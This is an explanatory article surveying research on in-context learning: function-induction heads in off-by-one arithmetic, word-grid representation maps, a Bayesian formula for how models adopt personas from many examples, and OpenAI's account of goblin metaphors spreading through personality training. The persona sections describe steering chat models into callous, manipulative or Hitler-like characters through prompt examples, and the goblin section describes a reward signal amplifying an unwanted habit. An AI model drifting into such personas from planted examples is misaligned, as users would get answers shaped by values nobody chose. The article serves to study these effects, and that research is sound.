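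To test whether the six heads help models handle new formats in general or only make sums too large by one, Ye's team disabled them in Gemma-2 during other tasks that add a shift to a familiar operation. In one, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, so that B became C. In another, a Caesar cipher, it had to replace a letter with the one two places later in the alphabet.

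Disabling the six heads sharply reduced accuracy on the shifted tasks, and the model largely went back to the unshifted answers. It still got 12% of the shifted multiple-choice answers and 36% of the cipher answers right. Disabling the three weaker heads as well reduced both figures to about zero. Those three heads may be more involved with letters than with numbers.

Gemma-2 did reasonably well on ciphers with shifts of one or two places in either direction and with forward shifts of 3 and 13, but not on ciphers with other shifts. Julius Caesar reportedly used a shift of 3, and internet users have long hidden spoilers with a shift of 13. Both probably appeared in the model's training data, so its success with them is weaker evidence that it can handle something new.

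Base-8 addition is harder because the model must adjust only some of the sums. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so 10 follows 7. In 25+16, the units digits add up to eleven, which is one eight and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 43 instead of the ordinary 41. When nothing carries, as in 60+16=76, the two systems agree. So a model can convert an ordinary two-digit answer by adding 2 whenever the units digits add up to 8 or more.

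| Units digits add up to | Correct adjustment | Gemma-2 made no change | Gemma-2 made the correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | none | 93% | – |
| 8 or 9 | both digits | 68% | 16% |
| 10 or more | units digit only | 83% | 14% |

Gemma-2 rarely made the adjustment when it needed to, even after 32 examples. If the units digits are evenly spread from 0 to 7, a model that ignored the examples and added normally would get 56% of the sums right. Gemma-2's rates work out to about 59%, so its overall score could look respectable even though it had barely learned the rule. The heads do contribute to the adjustments it made, since disabling them removed every one.

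These results support the idea that a model can handle a new format by recombining operations it has already learned. The same heads help to shift sums, cipher letters and answer choices, so the "+1" is at least partly separate from what it is applied to. But shifting by one is far simpler than carrying a style over to a new subject, and Ye's team claims only to have found one case of function induction, not a mechanism for every function.

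### Training from scratch

A model that has learned to add can't necessarily infer a false rule from examples. Ye's team trained small three-layer networks from scratch on prompts with five examples each. Networks trained only on ordinary addition got 98% of ordinary sums right and under 1% of off-by-one sums. When half of the training prompts were off by one, the networks got 54% of ordinary sums and 42% of off-by-one sums right, so they still weren't using the examples to tell which rule applied.

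The oddest result came from training on an equal mix of ordinary and off-by-two sums. These networks got 76% of off-by-one sums right, though their training data contained none. But they got only 16% of ordinary sums and 11% of off-by-two sums right, apparently because they had learned to give answers halfway between the two. A test of off-by-one addition alone would have made them appear to generalise impressively.

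*Assign and Add* (2026) trained a small network on a task that combines looking up a variable's value with modular addition, the same wrap-around arithmetic as in talkie's cipher problem. The network learned the two operations separately, using a modified induction head for the lookup, and could then combine them on inputs outside its training distribution.

### New symbols and larger models

Off-by-one addition uses familiar digits and equals signs, which may make the task harder. O'Brien's team compared prompts that swapped the meanings of ordinary operators, such as + and ×, with prompts that replaced the operators with letters, as in "5 A 4". In both cases, the model had to work out each symbol's meaning from examples.

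| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5 72B, swapped operators | Qwen2.5 72B, letters as operators |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.8% | 96.4% |
| 64 | 38.3% | 99.6% |
| 512 | 44.5% | 99.6% |

The model had little trouble with a new symbol for a familiar operation, but it still had difficulty after 512 examples when a familiar symbol had a new meaning.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained small networks on strings of equations such as "dc=c", in which the letters stood for different things in every sequence. From "dc=c", a network could infer that *d* leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition, so "dp=" should end in *p*. The networks were nearly perfect even on algebraic structures left out of training, but their accuracy fell to about 60% when they had to chain several equations together. Only the meanings of the letters were new in each sequence. The networks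 had learned the methods for working them out during training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would perform if it needed an operation it had never learned.

When given only examples, larger models followed false arithmetic rules more reliably, as measured by their average scores across all nine changes in *MatheMagic*.

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
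|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% |

The scores start near 20% because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. These models reasoned step by step before answering, whereas the models Ye's team studied had to answer immediately. GPT-5 could state a rule in words, check it against the examples and then apply it, so its success doesn't mean it uses the same kind of circuit as Gemma-2.

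Finding a rule and applying it are also separate problems. Given a description of the rule but no examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7%, well above its score with 512 examples and no description. The exception was arithmetic in a different number base, where the model got only 43.6% right even with the base stated and 512 examples.

However, describing a new rule to a model doesn't always override the usual one. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports that models told to read "AB" in a logic problem as "A or B" often still read it as "A and B". O'Brien's models may have been more likely to follow a new rule because their prompts began by stating that mathematical notation had changed.

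Sometimes the model should ignore the examples. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses prompts with examples in which the letter count for a sentence is always one too high, but tells the model to use ordinary counting for the last question. A model that applies the false rule there gets the answer wrong.

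## Giving familiar words new relations in the prompt

Ordinary words would seem even harder to redefine than the arithmetic operators in O'Brien's tests, because they have many more associations. "Apple", for example, is associated with fruit, pies, orchards and a computer company. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt alone can give such words new relations to one another.

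In one experiment, researchers placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid and gave the model the sequence of words visited on a long walk over it. Sixteen words can be arranged on a four-by-four grid in about 21 trillion ways, so the training data almost certainly lacks any particular arrangement, although every word in it is familiar.

### A walk over a grid of words

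A smaller grid might have "apple, sand, math" in the top row and "milk, opera, rock" below. A walk moves from each word to a random neighbour above, below, left or right. It might produce "apple sand opera milk apple sand math rock opera sand". The model receives only this list and has to predict the next word. The valid answers are "apple", "math" and "opera", the neighbours of "sand". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, its accuracy at this step is their sum, 0.8.

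Park and colleagues mostly used Llama-3.1-8B. They also arranged words in a ring, and there they gave the model random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk.

To see how the model represented the words, the researchers looked at its activations, the 4,096 numbers Llama computes for each word at each layer. These numbers depend on the preceding text, so they vary between occurrences of the same word. The researchers therefore took the last 50 words of the prompt and averaged the activations for each distinct word. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages differ most, and plotted each word along the first two to make a flat map.

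With little context, the map bore no relation to the grid. As the context grew, neighbouring words moved closer together until the map looked like the grid, slightly squashed at the edges. The result also depended on the layer. When "apple" and "orange" sat on opposite sides of a ring, their activations were close together in layer 6, as one would expect for two fruits, but almost opposite by layer 26 of 32.

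People seem to form similar maps. Park's team cite experiments in which people saw sequences of pictures that followed a hidden graph, and brain scans showed a structured representation of that graph. These experiments don't establish how well people would predict the next word in these walks, so they don't provide a human baseline for accuracy.

### Dirichlet energy

Flat maps of high-dimensional data can mislead, so the researchers also measured how close neighbours were in the full set of activations. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, is the sum of squared distances between the representations of neighbours:

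$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average activation for word *i*, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The formula counts each pair twice, which only doubles the result.

Suppose the words "apple", "sand" and "math" stand in a row, and each is represented by a single number. The table counts each pair of neighbours once.

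| Representations | apple | sand | math | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the row | 0 | 5 | 1 | 25 + 16 = 41 |
| In the order of the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Energy also falls if every number shrinks. Dividing the numbers in the first row by ten gives an energy of 0.41 without improving the order. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, neighbours or not. The first row then scores 41/42, or 0.98, whatever its scale, and the second scores 2/6, or 0.33.

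In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to predict valid words. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because both changes could have a common cause.

They also tested this more directly by altering the activation of the last word so that its position on the map matched that of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Matching a third principal component as well raised this to 68%. The position on the map therefore has some influence on the output, but the researchers call the test preliminary and the explanation incomplete.

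### The copying baseline

A model could also do well by copying. If "opera" followed "sand" earlier in the walk, it must be a neighbour of "sand", so it is a safe answer when "sand" comes up again. Park's team calculated how well a perfect copier would do if it needed to have seen the current word only once before. For *n* words and a context of *l* words, each drawn at random, the chance that the current word has already occurred is

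$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

They made a similar calculation for a copier that needs two earlier occurrences. For a grid of 25 words, the formulas give these results:

| Words of context | Copier that needs one occurrence | Copier that needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 6% |
| 25 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 87% | 60% |
| 100 | 98% | 91% |

Llama's accuracy rose very slowly at first and then much more steeply once the context reached a certain length, which matched neither curve. The researchers also argued that copying wouldn't explain why the representations reorganise.

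The mismatch rules out a copier that is fully confident after one or two occurrences, but real copying may be more gradual. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random sequences and found that their induction heads counted what had followed the current word. When the text began with a marker, the models also behaved as if they had added some imaginary observations to the real ones.

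Suppose these imaginary observations weigh as much as seven real ones and all favour invalid words. After *k* earlier occurrences of the current word, a copier would give valid neighbours a total probability of *k*/(*k* + 7). This probability would be 13% after one occurrence, 50% after seven and 90% after 63. Plotted against the logarithm of the context length, it also rises slowly at first and then faster, though without a sharp bend. D'Angelo's group didn't test graph tracing, so this calculation shows only that slow early progress is compatible with copying.

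### Shuffled days of the week

The words on the grid had no obvious relation to one another. For a harder test, Park and colleagues used the days of the week, which language models are known to represent in a circle. They arranged the days in a new ring that linked non-consecutive days. One such ring runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday.

In layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, along which the activations varied less. The ring's energy also fell in those two dimensions.

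The model learned the task anyway. Its first predictions followed the usual order of the week, but such predictions became much less common as soon as the prompt contradicted them. They then declined gradually, and with enough examples the model followed the new ring.

So the old association persisted in the activations after it had stopped determining the output. This is possible because principal components rank directions by how much the activations vary along them, not by how much they affect the next word. The same may happen when a model writes a bug report in the style of a bestiary. The usual associations of its words would still be present, and could affect the output again if the prompt gave only weak evidence for the new ones. But seven words on a ring are far simpler than a prose style, and the experiment didn't test whether the result extends to style.

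### The map as a byproduct of copying

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model solves the task by copying and that the map is a side effect. To support this, Arditi disabled attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B on the four-by-four grid, where guessing among the sixteen words would score about 19%.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Map of the words |
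|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | grid |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | still a grid |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | grid disrupted |

With 32 induction heads disabled, the map survived but accuracy more than halved. A good map is therefore not enough for good predictions.

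Arditi also explains how copying could create the map. Previous-token heads copy information into a word's activation from the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the word's activation becomes a mixture of its own activation and those of its neighbours.

The three words in a row show why this matters. Let *a*, *s* and *m* be the original representations of "apple", "sand" and "math", and suppose that they are unrelated (perpendicular vectors of length 1). Adding the average of its neighbours to each word gives

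$$\text{apple} = a + s, \qquad \text{sand} = s + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + m), \qquad \text{math} = m + s$$

"Sand" is now exactly halfway between the other two. The squared distance between neighbours has dropped from 2 to 0.5, while the squared distance between "apple" and "math" is still 2. The representations now reflect the order of the row, although no step in the process works out that order. When Arditi did the same with sixteen random vectors, a single round of mixing recreated the grid.

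This simple model doesn't explain why the map appears so late, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a fuller account in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. With more context, a word's average stabilises because the word has appeared next to all its neighbours many times. Each layer also repeats the mixing, which removes sharp differences between neighbours and preserves gradual differences across the grid. A word's original meaning fades if it consists mostly of these sharp differences.

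Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study, which proposed that the model searches for a low-energy arrangement. Their newer paper attributes the falling energy to mixing. It assumes certain types of attention pattern, but reports that they cover more than 70% of the attention connections in Llama. This makes it more plausible that the map is a byproduct of mixing, although another process could still use it.

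### Evidence for more than copying

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether Llama uses the map by removing the three dimensions that contained most of it. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, whereas removing three random dimensions had no effect. Disabling the top two copying heads as well lowered accuracy further. Ransome concludes that those heads contribute to the task partly through the map.

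However, the random control is weak because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the variation between words, while principal component analysis selects dimensions that contain a lot of it. Removing the map may therefore have made it harder for the model to distinguish the current word from the others. A better control would remove dimensions with as much variation but no information about the grid.

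In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) alternated between stretches of a walk over a grid and a walk over a ring. When both walks used the same sixteen words in equal proportion, Llama's activations contained both maps in separate dimensions. The researchers argue that simple copying would have produced a single blend of the two.

They also took the activation for the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. At layer 30, this switched the model's preference almost completely to the grid. The model even favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long and probably included those pairs, so the inserted activation could already have contained predictions copied from it. Kowalyshyn's group conclude that copying and inferring structure operate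 together, which their evidence for separate maps supports better than this experiment does.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against word-for-word copying. The prompt was generated by a walk on a hidden four-by-four grid. Each position stood for four related words, such as four animals or four foods, and each step produced one of the four at random. Certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions were left out, so "dog" might come before "bread" and "cat" before "rice", but "dog" never before "rice". Gemma-2-27B still scored the missing neighbours above words from positions that weren't adjacent, although the difference was smaller than for pairs that appeared in the prompt.

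Strict copying can't explain this result, but the model may not have needed a map of the whole grid. It had learned in training that dogs resemble cats, so a head that accepts near matches could apply what followed "cat" to "dog". If so, an old association helped the model learn a new relation, whereas in the weekday test the old order interfered. The study didn't include interventions on the model's activations, so its results don't show which mechanism was responsible.

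### Using the new relations for another task

A model that can use the map to continue a walk may be unable to use it for anything else. Lepori and colleagues tested this with four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2. All four could form such maps, and they reliably predicted valid words when the walk was part of their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the reply had to start with the next word, although the maps were just as good.

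We would expect this if the models were copying. At the start of a reply, the current token is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk, so an induction head would look up the wrong token.

In another test, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as linking each word to the one two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models got only about 40% right. Some got more than 75% right when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but had trouble working out the positions from the walk.

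Reasoning at length helped only partly. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the leading models in 2025, often did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, but this doesn't require knowing where each word belongs.

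## Taking on a persona from examples in the prompt

A model can pick up which words belong next to each other from a walk over a grid, and it can also pick up what kind of character is giving a series of answers. Bigelow and colleagues started from the inference-over-writers formula and measured how this depends on the number of answers. They put up to 128 examples in a prompt and found a short formula for the probability that the next answer fits the same persona.

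Each example is a question that quotes a statement and asks whether the model would say it, followed by "Yes" or "No". The statements come from a public collection written by language models. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) quotes two harmless ones, "I have some kind of conscious experience" and "I lack all conscious experiences". A persona that considers itself conscious would answer Yes to the first and No to the second. Each persona has 1,000 questions, and the answer that matches the persona is Yes for half of them, so a model can't succeed by always answering Yes.

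Bigelow's group wanted personas that post-trained models rarely show unprompted but can adopt after enough examples. Of the five main personas, three were callous, manipulative or self-absorbed, and two saw no basis for morality or no meaning in life. The group's main model was the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt length, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, added a new question, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

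The model's pre-training text no doubt includes such characters, but it probably lacks examples of an AI assistant answering dozens of questions in a row as one of them. Nobody outside Meta can check this, however, and the question sets had been public since 2022, so Meta may have trained Llama on some of them.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose there are only two possibilities: the answers come from the persona, or they don't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

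$$\text{log odds after } N \text{ examples} = \text{starting log odds} + \text{evidence from } N \text{ examples}$$

With natural logarithms, log odds of 0 mean an even chance, 2 means about 7 to 1 in favour, and −6 means about 400 to 1 against. The starting value, *b*, is negative for a persona the model seldom shows.

If every example added the same amount *A*, the evidence would be *AN*. Earlier studies of long prompts found that later examples change a model's predictions less than early ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that example number *n* adds only *A*/*n*<sup>α</sup>, where α is between 0 and 1. They approximate the sum with an integral:

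$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\, dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant γ measures how informative the examples are, and α sets how much later examples are discounted. There is no discount when α = 0. When α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

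The discount is an empirical finding. Under Bayes' rule, the hundredth example should count as much as the first if the examples are independent and each favours the persona equally. A model that follows the formula with α above 0 therefore updates too little. Imran and colleagues also found too little updating in the base version of the same model, using a different test.

The remaining term comes from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. To find the direction for a persona, Bigelow's group ran the model on questions followed by the answer that matches the persona, and on the same questions followed by the opposite answer. They averaged the last-token activations for each set and subtracted the second average from the first. They then added *m* times this difference to the activations in one layer (layer 12 for Llama) while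 the model read the prompt. A negative *m* steers the model away from the persona.

If the log odds depend linearly on how far the activations point in that direction, steering adds the same amount, *am*, whatever the prompt contains. This gives the full formula:

$$\text{log odds} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar linear shift in a simplified model's scores for possible next tokens. Since *am* doesn't depend on the examples, Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, as if the model had been more inclined towards the persona before reading anything. That is reasonable, but the same constant could equally represent one extra piece of evidence that is always present, and the model's behaviour alone can't distinguish between the two interpretations.

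The standard sigmoid function converts log odds into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log odds}}}$$

(One equation in the paper has a stray minus sign, which with this function would make examples lower the probability. The paper's final formula for the log odds has the right signs.)

### Why behaviour can seem to change suddenly

With the invented values *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds without steering are √*N* − 6. They reach zero at 36 examples, the crossover point past which the persona is more likely than not. If steering adds 2, the log odds are √*N* − 4 and the crossover moves to 16 examples.

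| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability, steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

Setting the log odds to zero and solving for *N* gives the crossover in general:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

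With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so modest steering can move the crossover substantially. For example, steering that contributes −2 would move it from 36 examples to 64.

The log odds rise steadily, by 2 in each row of the table. But the first four examples raise the probability only from 0.2% to 2%, so someone who samples twenty answers will probably see no change. Between 16 and 36 examples, the same increase in log odds raises the probability from 12% to 50%, which is easy to notice. The model moves towards the persona from the start, but the early changes are too small to show up in its answers.

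The way a program chooses the answer can make the change look even sharper. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable answer, so the persona's answer never appears after 35 examples, when its probability is 48%, but always appears after 37, when its probability is 52%.

### How well the formula fits

The formula has four adjustable numbers, *a*, *b*, γ and α. Bigelow and colleagues fitted them separately for each model and persona, using averages for 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the results for the ones left out.

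| Model | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with held-out crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |

The largest model began to match the personas after only a few examples. All four models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the numbers for a current commercial model could be very different.

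These correlations are impressive for such a simple formula, but the test was easier than they suggest. Many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place will correlate well with them. Most of the left-out steering strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit. A harder test would fit the formula to prompts with up to 16 examples and predict what happens at 128. For traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

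Each data point is also an average over 100 prompts. If the model switched abruptly to the persona in every prompt, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still rise smoothly. A good fit to the averages therefore doesn't show that any single conversation changes gradually. In earlier experiments with coin flips, Bigelow and Lubana found abrupt switches of this kind in GPT-3.5.

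The formula describes the effect of steering only up to a certain strength. When Bigelow's group steered more strongly than that, the answers drifted towards an even split between Yes and No, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on one other small model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

The formula also applies beyond personas. In another test, the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the labels in the examples were permuted, so that good news might be labelled "neutral". The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, which agrees with O'Brien's finding that models have trouble when a familiar symbol takes on a new meaning. The test had three labels but only two competing concepts, the usual labelling and the permuted one.

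Ordinary prose involves more possibilities than that, and some sentences provide more evidence than others. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad, frightening and so on the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The researchers note that such changes are hard to model directly because the amount of evidence varies enormously from text to text. The same problem would arise with a prose style. One sentence might contain four archaic words and the next none, so the number of sentences would be a poor measure of how much evidence the model has.

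### Facts about a person the prompt never names

Yes-or-no questions can't show whether a persona carries over to other kinds of question. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested this with biographical facts. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions with first-person answers that were true of Adolf Hitler but harmless in themselves, such as being born in Austria near the German border. None of the answers named him or mentioned politics or ethics.

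With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name, birthplace and parents. With 15, it did so almost every time. The researchers report that the curve fits the formula well. They also asked unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate how well the answers matched ordinary human values. The average rating fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of them about everyday life or science, it fell only from 91 to 74. The persona therefore affected answers on subjects that the examples never touched, but less so where Hitler's views had little bearing on the answer.

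The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have to fit a coherent character who is well represented in the pre-training data. In the formula, γ would be close to zero when the examples don't indicate a particular character.

One result doesn't fit the formula in its simple form. The researchers mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts between start and end markers and ordinary assistant answers without markers. The model took on the persona when a question had the markers and mostly remained an assistant when it didn't. Swapping the markers reversed the effect. A single running total of evidence can't produce both behaviours from one prompt, so the model must have kept something like a separate total for each kind of question.

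Berczi's team think that this kind of persona is largely role-play, rather than a sign that the model believes it is Hitler, because the models often work out that the user wants them to imitate somebody. A reader who repeated part of the experiment in a slightly different format got replies in which Llama discussed the person described instead of speaking as him.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for signs of belief by training a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using Llama 3.3 70B's activations. They then gave the model personas such as Charles Darwin and applied the classifier to false statements that people of the period accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. After 32 biographical examples, these statements scored slightly closer to "true" than other falsehoods did, but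 still far from the scores for facts. The classifier may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, which would also explain the small difference. Either way, the odds in Bigelow's formula are best taken as odds about which character is speaking, not about whether the character's statements are true.

### Surprisal on text written in a role

The formula was fitted to the model's answers, but the same kind of updating should also be visible in the surprisal of text a model reads. If the model initially predicts an assistant's writing and the text is by a pirate, surprisal should be high at the opening and lower later, as with the word "alas" in the earlier example of an unusual writer.

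G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested this on the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The model played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and answered a question about looking at the stars in each role. It read each answer twice, once with the instruction to play that role and once with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high with the assistant instruction as with the role instruction. By token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably.

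This is consistent with the model gradually inferring the role, but the evidence is thin. It covers only three roles and one question, and G. describes the Bayesian interpretation as speculative. The curves also show the average from the first token up to each point, which makes it hard to tell how quickly the model adjusted. If the plain instruction added 3 bits to each of the first ten tokens and nothing afterwards, the average gap would be 3 bits at token 10, 1.5 at token 20 and about 0.4 at token 80, so the curves would keep converging long after the model had fully adapted.

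The first token's surprisal was also oddly high. It was 22 to 32 bits even with the matching role, which means the model gave the token a probability of less than one in a million. A model should almost never produce a token that improbable, so this may be an artefact of how the text was put back into the prompt. It affects both readings, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

A larger experiment supports the finding that text written in a role is harder to predict without that role. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had the same model write as each of eight personas and then read every text as each of the eight. They measured entropy, which is the average surprisal the model expects for the next token. Entropy was lowest when the reading persona matched the writing one, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the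 base model. So post-training seems to give the assistant a high starting probability and also to make the model unusually certain about how the assistant will continue.

Some roles are closer to the assistant than others. G. asked the model, with no role assigned, whether it had written certain one-sentence news summaries. The model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. Evidently, little in the librarian's style suggests a different writer.

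### How far prompted personas reach

Most people who want a persona describe it instead of supplying dozens of examples. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied short descriptions such as "You accept moderate risk" and "You use social media daily". It covered 57 attributes, including age, occupation, values and habits, in seven open base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

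The researchers measured each effect as a change in log odds. Suppose a question offers a safe option and an adventurous one. If changing the description from cautious to bold raises the log odds of the adventurous option by 0.5 in the base model and by 1 in the post-trained version, post-training has multiplied the effect by 2. They estimated such multipliers from 181 questions and used them to predict the post-trained models' answers to 45 new questions.

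A single multiplier for all attributes worked fairly well. Separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question improved the predictions slightly in six of the seven pairs. The largest improvement was in OLMo-3, where they removed about 8% of the remaining squared error. Post-training strengthened most effects in OLMo-3 but weakened the effect of gender, and a single multiplier can't capture both changes. For fine-tuned personas, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how often a persona appears outside the subject of its training often depends in a regular way on how often it appears within that subject.

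These patterns didn't transfer well from one model to another. Zhou's team took the multipliers from one pair, rescaled them to suit another, and used them to predict that pair's answers. In 40 of 42 cases, this did worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair. After the prompt was reworded, multipliers fitted to the new wording beat the old ones in all six pairs tested. But changing only the sample questions in the prompt, or the country in the description, often did little harm.

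An attribute also has much less influence when it is part of a longer description. In the base models, a trait inserted into a full personal profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. Bigelow's formula can produce a reduction this large. With the invented values above, the 36th example adds only about 8% as much as the first. But those examples all support the same persona, while a profile lists different traits that may have conflicting effects. The trait's position in a long prompt could matter too, and Zhou and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

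Answers that change predictably with the persona may still be wrong about people. The researchers compared models with real survey results from the United States. When they split the human respondents into two halves, the halves agreed 95% of the time on which of two groups was more likely to give a certain answer. The models picked the right group only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas matched the human answers less well. Correcting for overconfidence removed most of that difference, but it couldn't fix cases where a model had picked the wrong group.

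## How goblins spread from one ChatGPT personality to others

A persona that comes only from a prompt ends with the conversation. But training a model to play a persona better changes its weights, and a habit learned for that persona can then appear in conversations where nobody asked for the persona. OpenAI saw this happen in 2025 and 2026, when ChatGPT began to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, whatever the subject.

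Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's own explanation, *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. These are relative figures, so a word that went from 4 to 11 in every 100,000 answers would also be up by 175%.

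Mentions of goblins rose much more with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, such as Friendly, Professional or Nerdy. Each had its own system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Goblins were especially common under the Nerdy prompt, which began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". Its instructions included undercutting pretension with playful language, but the published parts don't mention creatures.

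### The reward for playful answers

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its models to play these personalities. During this training, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and the model's weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from the training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with those words.

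Chance probably doesn't explain this. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to go either way in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour creatures in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. But the 76.2% figure doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured creatures.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect because it compounds. Suppose that each round of training draws pairs of answers from the model and trains it to imitate the better one in each pair, and that an answer with a goblin beats one without 60% of the time. If 1% of the answers contain a goblin, about 1.2% of the winners do. After 13 rounds, goblins would be about ten times as common. Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, but it amplifies small preferences in much the same way.

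### Concentrated in one personality but not confined to it

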